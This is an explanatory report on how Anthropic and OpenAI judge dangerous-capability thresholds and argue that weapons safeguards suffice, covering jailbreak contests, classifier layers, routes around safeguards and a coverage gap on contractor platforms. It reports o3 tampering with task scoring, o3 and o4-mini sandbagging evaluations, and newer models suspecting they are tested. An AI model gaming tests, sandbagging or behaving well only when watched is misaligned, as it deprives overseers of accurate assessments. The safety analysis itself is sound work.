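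Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before determining whether the model needed them. It said it was still investigating and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. Anthropic called the decision proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But according to the same announcement, the policy requires the higher standard whenever Anthropic has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 until its investigation had ruled out the need for ASL-3.

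OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could give a novice meaningful help. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that field. OpenAI's framework did not require it to treat a model as over the threshold when the evidence was uncertain, as Anthropic's rule would have, but the committee chose to do so in both cases.

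### The 2026 models and the second biological threshold

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, so version 2.2 no longer applies. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, notes that version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause development if models became too capable for the company to keep safe. The biological and chemical thresholds are now called CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones.

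Anthropic no longer makes an inability claim at the lower level. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 stated that the model had reached CB-1, meaning it could give someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known weapon. This is firmer than what Anthropic said about Opus 4.

Anthropic now makes the inability claim about a higher threshold, CB-2, the point at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, because it had not improved on several of the weaknesses behind the Mythos 5.1 judgment.

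The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

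In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card's evidence. Teams of experts used the model to work on research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. No report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also saw pervasive failures of judgement, such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was. But they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.

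The model therefore saves experts much more time than its predecessor did, but its ideas remain poor. Whether that counts as inability depends on which measurement matters more for developing a weapon. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. He asks the same question about cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 cannot yet run fully autonomous operations with new offensive techniques, though it has nearly reached the maximum score on one of the main tests.

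These trials are also slow to repeat. In an independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was from May 2026. Anthropic made three CB-2 decisions in the ten weeks from 1 September to 9 November, and each had to hold for a stronger model than the human-intensive evaluations had originally tested.

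### A threshold met by expectation

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the company rule out both of its AI-research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That inability claim was plausible in April 2025, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal a limit, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

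*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two other ways Anthropic can now judge whether it has met its AI-research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to greater acceleration.

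In 2026 the measured pace came very close to that level. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations were inclined to think it had not.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's benchmark scores rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

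On 9 November, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It estimated the pace of progress at 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were two or higher. The next day, in an amendment to the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

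Zinner notes that the two documents are compatible, because one assesses a single model and the other the company's direction. But whether the threshold is met depends on the burden of proof. Under policy 2.2, Anthropic would have had to rule out a doubling, and an estimate with about a one-in-three chance of being at least two would fail that test. If it has to observe a doubling instead, 1.88 falls just short. thezvi argues on these grounds that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as reaching the threshold. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. However, a pace of two would not be enough by itself, because automation also has to account for a substantial part of it.

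Basing the decision on a forecast has a clear advantage here, because benchmarks measure models only after the research behind them has finished. Anthropic admits in the filing that it did not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Zinner reports that the missing material includes forecasts for future models.

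In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

### When a low score may not mean low ability

All these decisions assume that a model tries its best when tested. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI's framework lets testers either find a way to draw out the hidden ability or replace the measured score with a cautious estimate of how high it might have been. Heron, the invented model, scored 25 against a danger mark of 60. If it might have held back by as much as 40 points, its developer would have to treat the score as 65 and give up the inability claim.

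It is hard to know whether to apply such a correction and how large it should be. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but warned that the outputs would not necessarily reveal it. METR did catch o3 cheating in about 1% of task attempts. On one task, which was to make a piece of software run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 and o4-mini a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. The models then sometimes sandbagged evaluations when this served the goal and they could plausibly deny it.

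To underperform only in tests, a model must recognise when it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed, among the limits of its safety argument, the possibility that such awareness was more common than the company believed.

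A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well only because it thinks someone is watching, so the suspicion most directly affects tests of conduct. It matters for a capability test if the model also has some reason to do badly. Suspicion alone does not show that a model is hiding a capability, but it removes one reason for dismissing sandbagging, which is that the model could not tell a test from real work. After testing o3, METR advised examining models during training and testing specifically for sandbagging, because tests of a finished model let outsiders give only limited assurances.

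A model that hides its abilities remains a problem when a company relies on safeguards. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it still had to rule out the need for ASL-4, and such a model could have passed that check too.

### Is "cannot rule out" a good enough reason?

Critics can fairly object that "cannot rule out" describes the testers' knowledge more than the model. A developer might use the phrase for a model that is almost certainly dangerous, or for a fairly harmless one that it has tested badly. The public learns that the company has added safeguards but not whether it thinks the chance of real danger is 5% or 60%. Meanwhile, filters wrongly block some legitimate users' requests. And once the safeguards are running, the developer has less reason to finish investigating whether the model is dangerous.

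The usual reply is that waiting for proof is worse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, argue that flawed assessments can create a false sense of security. They particularly distrust assessments that treat tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice, as a barrier to making weapons. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Their criticism is relevant to the o3 decision because OpenAI's evidence included a test of tacit knowledge.

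OpenAI tracks only harms whose effects are immediate or beyond remedy. This is another reason not to wait, because if a disaster shows that a developer's inability claim was false, the developer cannot undo the damage.

Acting early can be justified even when danger is unlikely. In the invented Heron 2 example, the model added £365 million a year in expected damage without safeguards and £35 million with them, a saving of £330 million. Suppose the company is unsure whether Heron 2 has the dangerous capability, and that the model would add no damage if it doesn't. If safeguards cost £20 million a year in computing, staff and lost business, they are worth having once the chance that it does exceeds about 6%, because 6% of £330 million is roughly £20 million.

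The same calculation supports part of the objection, because it needs a probability and "cannot rule out" does not provide one. Anthropic came closer for AI research, where it published an estimate and a confidence interval. Critics such as thezvi could then use the company's own numbers to dispute its decision, which was impossible with the verbal comparisons for Opus 4.

Later events support the precaution. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower biological threshold. Within 16 months, it stated that a far more capable model, Mythos 5.1, had reached it. This doesn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but Anthropic was right to expect that it would soon need the safeguards, and by then it had more than a year's experience of running them.

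Precaution was practical in these cases because the developers had safeguards ready. Policy 2.2 did not yet specify the ASL-4 protections for the next biological threshold. OpenAI has to halt further development at its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. A developer that cannot rule out one of these higher thresholds may therefore have to stop work, which gives it a much stronger motive to find its evidence of inability convincing.

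## How did Anthropic argue that its ASL-3 safeguards were enough?

Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 4 as a model that might have crossed the lower weapons threshold, so it needed a safeguard claim, which it made in its ASL-3 safeguards report of May 2025. Anthropic argued that an amateur who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months would need a universal jailbreak to get past the refusals and filters. Such jailbreaks take skill and time to find and tend to make the model's answers worse, and Anthropic expects to fix them quickly once it learns of them. It concluded that an amateur is therefore unlikely to get good help for long enough.

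### Reading "robust" as "significant obstacles"

Policy 2.2 required safeguards that made Anthropic robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this mostly qualitatively, as identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. AISI's example safety case instead estimates expected damage per year, but Anthropic said nobody could yet ground such a figure in real-world statistics.

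Anthropic defended this reading partly by pointing to the commitment's original aim, which was to end a situation where almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. It rejected two stricter readings as disproportionately burdensome. One would have required it to block every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other to block the likely paths with complete certainty. The policy also provides for monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if the defences had to be perfect.

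One of the policy's seven specific criteria falls in the wide range between a significant obstacle and a perfect barrier. Red-teaming must demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. An obstacle that delays an attacker by a week may be significant without making success highly unlikely. Anthropic cited its red-team and pre-release results under this criterion but did not convert them into a probability. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic met two of the other criteria, because it kept the details of its threat models and its assessment of partners' systems internal.

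### An attacker who needs weeks of help

The premise about sustained help determines which attacks count as serious. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers specific and correct. It treated both universality and answer quality as matters of degree. To develop its threat models, Anthropic consulted the advisory firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on a workshop run by the industry body Frontier Model Forum.

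The safeguards therefore do not have to stop everything. When it announced the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic said they were not meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that are already easy to find.

Anthropic left out of its main analysis the possibility that a single session would be enough, reasoning that someone with months to spend would gain far more from repeated advice. thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a weapons project may be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case a single good answer could help a great deal. Anthropic's reasoning doesn't answer this objection, because a short interaction could be enough even if long ones are more useful.

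### The layers of protection

The first layer is the refusal training that Anthropic's models already had under ASL-2. The second is a pair of real-time classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), developers begin with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Claude uses the list to write many example questions and answers. The developers then translate these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results, adding harmless examples to reduce false alarms. In the paper of the same title, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain that the output classifier stops many common jailbreaks by itself, while the input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier.

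The remaining layers are for attacks that get through. Anthropic ran slower classifiers over conversations afterwards and paid people between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks. It calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. Outside firms watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, though a more fundamental flaw might take weeks or months.

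These later layers help only if Anthropic finds out about the jailbreak. If someone discovers one and keeps it secret, it will not appear in the bounty programme or on a forum, and the main remaining way to detect it is the slower monitoring of past conversations.

### Four people out of 339

Anthropic's best-known evidence comes from a public contest in February 2025. Participants tried to get a classifier-protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

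According to the contest post, Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a truly universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, partly because the participant had to supply pieces of the last answer. The other two had answered every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition. The safeguards report cites all four as evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, which slightly understates Anthropic's case.

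The 335 failures are weaker evidence than they look, because most of those participants probably stopped well short of the hours that any success took. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of roughly 11 hours each, while the successful ones needed at least three times as long. Anthropic's threat model concerns people willing to spend weeks or months.

The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it would investigate suspicious accounts and patch weaknesses.

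In other ways the contest was harder. It used an earlier version of the classifiers that was larger than the one Anthropic put into production. Anthropic had also let this version block more harmless requests, so it could be stricter. Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust for these reasons. The contest's questions also concerned chemistry, while Anthropic's main worry is biology, and it had found that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others.

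An earlier trial shows how much the false-alarm rate matters. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and reports that 183 of them took part actively, spending more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None of them got all ten forbidden answers with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic could not release it as it was.

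### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Even a successful jailbreak may leave an attacker with poor advice. To measure the quality of the advice, Anthropic gave each contest answer a point for every important detail it shared with the answers of a helpful-only model. The table gives the two average scores Anthropic reported, with their ratio added.

| Question | Jailbroken answers that passed | Pass mark | Helpful-only answers | Jailbroken score as a share of helpful-only |
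|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher than the jailbroken scores. That is true for seven of the questions, but on question 2 the jailbroken answers scored higher. This may be because the jailbroken average leaves out every answer that failed, while the helpful-only average does not. The pass mark on question 2 was close to the helpful-only average, so leaving out the failures could have been enough to reverse the order.

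The larger problem is that, as Anthropic acknowledges, participants moved on as soon as they passed. On six of the eight questions, the jailbroken average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark, so the table mostly shows where people stopped. Someone who kept going might have extracted more.

The contest does offer better evidence that a universal jailbreak doesn't give its user every answer without further work. People who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three hours of work to answer the eighth. They needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to answer the sixth.

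### Testing the version for release

Because the contest classifiers differed from the production ones, Anthropic also tested the version it planned to release. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks, which produced about 10,000 test cases. The system blocked 99.7% of them, so roughly 30 got through.

A second test reused attacks from the bounty programme that had extracted at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The release version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system, in which red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak after thousands of hours. About a quarter as many attacks got past the release version, which partly eases the worry that smaller classifiers would be weaker.

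Both tests replay known attacks. They are good evidence that the release version resists old attacks at least as well as its predecessor, but they cannot show how long it would take to find a new one. Human testers found several working jailbreaks before release. Anthropic said that most of these produced much worse answers than an unprotected model would give, and that it had effective fixes for all of them.

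Anthropic also checked whether the classifiers detected the right subject matter. The classifiers blocked every prompt or answer from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% from a virology test and 64.6% from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not expect them to block everything in the two outside tests, because the tests' designers had left out the most dangerous questions.

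To test its repairs, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date. It had language models write variations on the earlier attacks, trained a classifier on those variations and tested it on the later attacks. Their success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though Anthropic said putting it into production could take days. All the prompts came from the same red-teaming project, so the result applies best to variations on a familiar attack. Anthropic expected some future attacks to need entirely different defences.

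### A capability test inside the safeguard case

A small uplift trial comes closest to measuring real help. Anthropic recruited 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. Eight participants could only search the internet, eight also had a helpful-only model, and the last eight had a protected model and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert red-teamer.

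The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group. It concluded that this jailbreak had badly weakened the model, and warned against assuming that every jailbreak would do the same.

This part of the safeguard case is a capability argument. The jailbreak had already bypassed the protections, so Anthropic was arguing that the jailbroken model was too weak to be of much use. That argument can fail in the same ways as any other inability claim. The participants used a ready-made jailbreak, and a skilled attacker might refine it until the answers improved, just as better elicitation can raise a model's score on a capability test.

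The trial also cannot show that the jailbroken model was no better than the internet. With eight people in each group, a standard statistical test would miss a true difference of one standard deviation more than half the time. For example, if the internet group's plans scored 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the test would usually miss an increase in the true average to 38%, about 1.5 times as high.

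Missing an effect of that size might not matter much. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* put the uplift from an unprotected Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 1.53 times in a similar trial, and Anthropic had judged that model safe to release without ASL-3. The uplift from an unprotected Opus 4 was 2.53 times, below the threshold of 2.8. The firmest finding of the 24-person trial is therefore the gap between the jailbroken and helpful-only groups, which indicates that the jailbreak destroyed much of the model's usefulness, though not necessarily all.

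The jailbreak group also had three days for the task, while the others had two. Anthropic added the day because technical problems had delayed access to the models and the tool. The extra day should have helped this group, which makes its poor result more striking, but the technical problems may have hurt its performance. There were too few participants to separate the two effects.

### Seven ways around the safeguards

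To decide whether the safeguards were sufficient overall, Anthropic considered seven ways an attacker might still get help.

| What the attacker does | Why Anthropic thought the risk was low |
|---|---|
| Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Few people can find one, and Anthropic would notice and repair it quickly |
| Finds a universal jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and other red-teamers |
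| Gets a secret one from someone else | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it would risk detection |
| Abuses an exemption for trusted users, for example with a stolen key | Anthropic vets and monitors these users and sets security requirements for them |
| Steals the model's weights | Security controls would stop the vast majority of attackers |
| Uses a stolen copy that a thief has made widely available | The thief would also have to share it without Anthropic shutting it down |
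| Asks harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to catch this |

Anthropic considered the first of these the most important. It expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". This estimate was a judgement rather than a calculation, based on the red-team evidence and Anthropic's confidence that it could fix jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic also expected few people to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers blocked only a narrow range of uses and legitimate users could apply for an exemption.

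The estimate alone doesn't show that the risk is low. Over a 90-day project, an attacker would have a working jailbreak on 9 to 18 days. If each answer took three hours, the shortest time anyone needed for the last question in the contest, someone working 12 hours a day could get four answers a day, or 36 to 72 in all, which is already "dozens". For the risk to be low, jailbreaks would also have to make the answers considerably worse or work on far fewer than one day in ten. Anthropic expected at least some loss of quality, and said it would consider more costly measures if jailbreaks turned out to be more common.

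Blocking the two routes that involve stolen weights depends on security, a separate part of ASL-3. In the announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A complete model is a very large file, so slowing the transfer gives staff time to notice a theft. However, according to Anthropic, the policy change of 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the security standard must stop, while the previous version had excluded only those working for a state. According to rud.is, sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers were still out of scope in August 2026.

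### Newer classifiers and newer jailbreaks

Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the older design, which used separate input and output classifiers, and found more weaknesses than the 2025 contest had. Over about 695,000 queries, red-teamers found 13 serious jailbreaks, defined as those that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and they took 27 hours to find on average.

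The new design judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. Red-teamers testing its first version found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate. They found only one that answered all eight questions, after 100 hours. Because they found so few jailbreaks, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

This version took about 50% more computing power to run than its predecessor, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight first stage that checks every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort, so a bounty programme can evidently fail to find a jailbreak that a better-equipped attacker would.

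The final version also monitors signals inside the main model as that model generates text. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with the 0.38% refusal rate reported for the earlier system, and needs about one-fortieth as much compute as the first version of the new design. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. These results address a major weakness of the 2025 evidence, because Anthropic no longer has to choose between a strict filter and a usable one. Given what happened with the previous version, however, they do not establish that expert attackers would fail too.

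Cunningham and colleagues also tested how much jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities. Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They concluded that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that preserve even more of the model's ability. The jailbreak in the 24-person trial may therefore have reduced the model's abilities more than is typical.

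### The first nine months in use

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had been publicly available since it introduced the safeguards, a much better record than having one available one day in every five to ten. Its outside investigators had found none in private spaces either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the investigators had looked in the wrong places.

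Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme and outside red-teamers had privately reported some jailbreaks. By then the programme paid up to $45,000 and had more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic had fixed all but the latest jailbreaks, but the fixes had taken longer than it hoped. The 2025 report had measured how fast Anthropic could build a new classifier, which was evidently not the slow part of a fix. thezvi interprets the August 2026 *Risk Report* as showing that AISI finds new jailbreaks much more successfully than Anthropic's other sources do. If so, Anthropic depends heavily on one outside team to find the jailbreaks it needs to fix.

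Anthropic had also given less priority to one of its original layers, the slower monitoring of past conversations, because the results were not useful enough to act on. That weakened the defence against someone who keeps a jailbreak secret. By August Anthropic was partly changing course and, rud.is reports, planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a weapons project can consist of requests that look harmless until someone reads them together.

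The number of exemptions from the classifiers had grown. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000, and a few hundred other users had their own. Anthropic also offered a version without required classifiers on the US government's secret networks, with no limit on the number of users with the necessary clearance. In November 2025 it had started exempting individual employees at large organisations instead of the whole organisation. Anthropic still considered abuse of an exemption unlikely, but now added that it was "not implausible".

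Anthropic rated the overall risk from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it relied mainly on an inability claim. It had not yet extended its strongest classifiers to cover these weapons because it feared this would obstruct valuable medical research.

### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its tests showed Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. It therefore launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flags a question, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

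The block is this wide because the same request can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone making a weapon. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, after which Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. In its misuse report for December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes cases across seven kinds of harm and says all but one involved models less capable than the Fable and Mythos class.

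In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly benefits students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work without special access.

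In 2025, Anthropic expected little interest in jailbreaks partly because its classifiers affected so few legitimate users. Wide blocking weakens that argument, because a classifier that blocks ordinary biologists gives many more people a reason to look for a way past it. Users still get an answer from the weaker model, which reduces that incentive, but its answers are least satisfactory for the experts best able to find a jailbreak.

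### Eleven months without the classifiers

The most serious known failure was a gap in coverage rather than a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic left its biology classifiers off on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models, from May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards began, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic left the vetting to its vendors, many of which could not have screened out even an amateur attacker.

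A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The later layers of protection relied on that record, so they could not work either.

Anthropic used another Claude model to search the stored conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

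The check is reassuring, but Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job, and staff read fewer than one in ten of the flagged conversations from that group.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most conversations were short. This reasoning again relies on the premise that an attacker needs sustained help. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so some could have put together months of help from many short conversations.

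The list of seven routes also left out this kind of gap. The closest item is exemptions for trusted users, but Anthropic had not vetted the people using the contractor platforms or meant to exempt them. In 2025 it had promised to check that its classifiers were running wherever people could use the models. By February 2026 it was sending identical test prompts through Amazon's, Google's and its own systems, but it had not considered those platforms a source of risk.

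In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a stolen key to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out, after an outside tip.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. thezvi similarly writes that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found a route without classifiers. Red-teaming hours and blocking rates measure only the routes where the classifiers are running.

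## What must an OpenAI safeguards report show?

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that has reached the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff argue that the safeguards meet this standard in a Safeguards Report to the Safety Advisory Group. They have to start from the planned release and list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 argument concentrated on one attacker, an amateur who needs weeks of help.

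### Matching each path to a safeguard

For each path to harm, staff choose one or more safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a result it must reach. The report shows which safeguards and security controls address each path and gives evidence that they work. It must also assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and state any notable limitations of the information.

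Part of a report on Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, might look like this:

| Path to harm | Claim | Safeguard | Measure and required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur jailbreaks the chatbot | Robustness | Refusal training | Red-teamers need at least two days per answer |
| An amateur gets past the refusals | Usage monitoring | Classifiers and a team that bans users | The team bans 95% of test attackers within a day |
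| A customer abuses an exemption | Trust-based access | Checks on identity and employer | Staff turn away all 20 fake applicants |
| Heron 2 carries out an attack by itself | Lack of autonomous capability | None | Heron 2 fails every long task unless a person directs it |

OpenAI used to check safeguards by running the capability tests again on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. A low score on those tests would show that the public Heron 2 declines the 100 questions as written, but not which safeguard layer blocked them or how long that layer would hold against a determined attacker.

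Separate measurements solve this problem, but staff still have to combine them. Suppose that in separate tests Heron 2's refusals and classifiers each stop 90% of attacks. If the two layers fail independently, 1% of attacks succeed, but the figure could be close to 10% if the disguises that get past the model also get past the classifiers. OpenAI does not specify how to estimate residual risk from such results, and it does not ask for an estimate of yearly damage like the one in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model.

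OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse existing ones. For example, it applied the same safeguards to the models in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* as it described in the original GPT-5.6 system card. But evidence about an earlier model's refusals may not apply to a new model, which has to learn to refuse again.

### Three claims about malicious users

OpenAI allows three kinds of claim about people who try to misuse a model. Staff must cover every plausible known path to misuse with at least one of these kinds of claim.

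Robustness is the claim that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, for instance because it refuses and its refusals withstand jailbreaks. The evidence might be how far red-teamers get with given resources, how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier releases, or the results of a public jailbreak bounty.

When OpenAI relies on usage monitoring, it accepts that the model will sometimes help a malicious user, but claims that it can stop that user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The monitoring must therefore be fast as well as accurate. OpenAI suggests measuring what share of harmful conversations the monitors catch, what share of their alarms are false, how quickly staff respond and how long a newly discovered jailbreak keeps working. Red-teamers can also test how many accounts they can open without detection, because a ban achieves little if the user can simply open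 another account.

For trust-based access, where safety depends on who the users are, OpenAI can point to identity checks, established customer relationships and limits that vary by user. It applied this approach to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and defenders would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life sciences research, also has a section on trust-based access.

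This third claim has the weakest evidence. The only test OpenAI lists is to widen access in stages and watch for abuse. Good behavior by the first hundred vetted laboratories is little evidence that the next thousand will behave well, and a patient attacker could also behave well until they were ready to attack.

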